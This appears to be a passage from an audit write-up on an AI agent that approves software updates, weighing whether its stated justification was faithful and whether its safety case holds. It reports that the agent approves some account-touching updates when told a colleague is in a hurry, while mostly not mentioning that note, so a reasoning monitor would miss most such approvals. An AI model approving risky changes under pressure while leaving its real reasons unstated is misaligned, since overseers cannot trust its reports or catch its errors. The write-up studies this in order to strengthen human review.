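The agent usually withholds approval when either premise no longer holds, so both stated reasons seem to have contributed to its decision. The note had almost no effect on whether the agent approved the original update. On the available evidence, the agent's justification was faithful but included a false premise. However, the last row shows that the note does sway the agent when an update touches accounts.

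The company should record the three verdicts separately.

| Question | Verdict | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow? | Yes | If both premises are true, this update cannot alter user data |
| Are the premises true? | The first is true and the second is false | This update changes only the logging module |
| Did the stated reasons cause the approval? | Yes, as far as the tests show | The agent approved this update because it accepted both premises |

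The company can release the update based on the engineer's argument. It can't yet let the agent work without human review, because the audit has refuted two of the claims in the agent's safety case. Logging updates can alter user data, and the agent approves some updates to accounts, especially when a colleague is in a hurry.

The third claim also needs work, because a monitor that looks for mentions of the note would miss 25 of the 31 approvals in the last row if only six mention it. Telling the agent about the nightly program should improve its decisions, since it seems to use the second premise, but would not remove the note's influence. A simpler repair is a program that sends an update to a human reviewer if it changes any file outside the logging module or any code that records logins.
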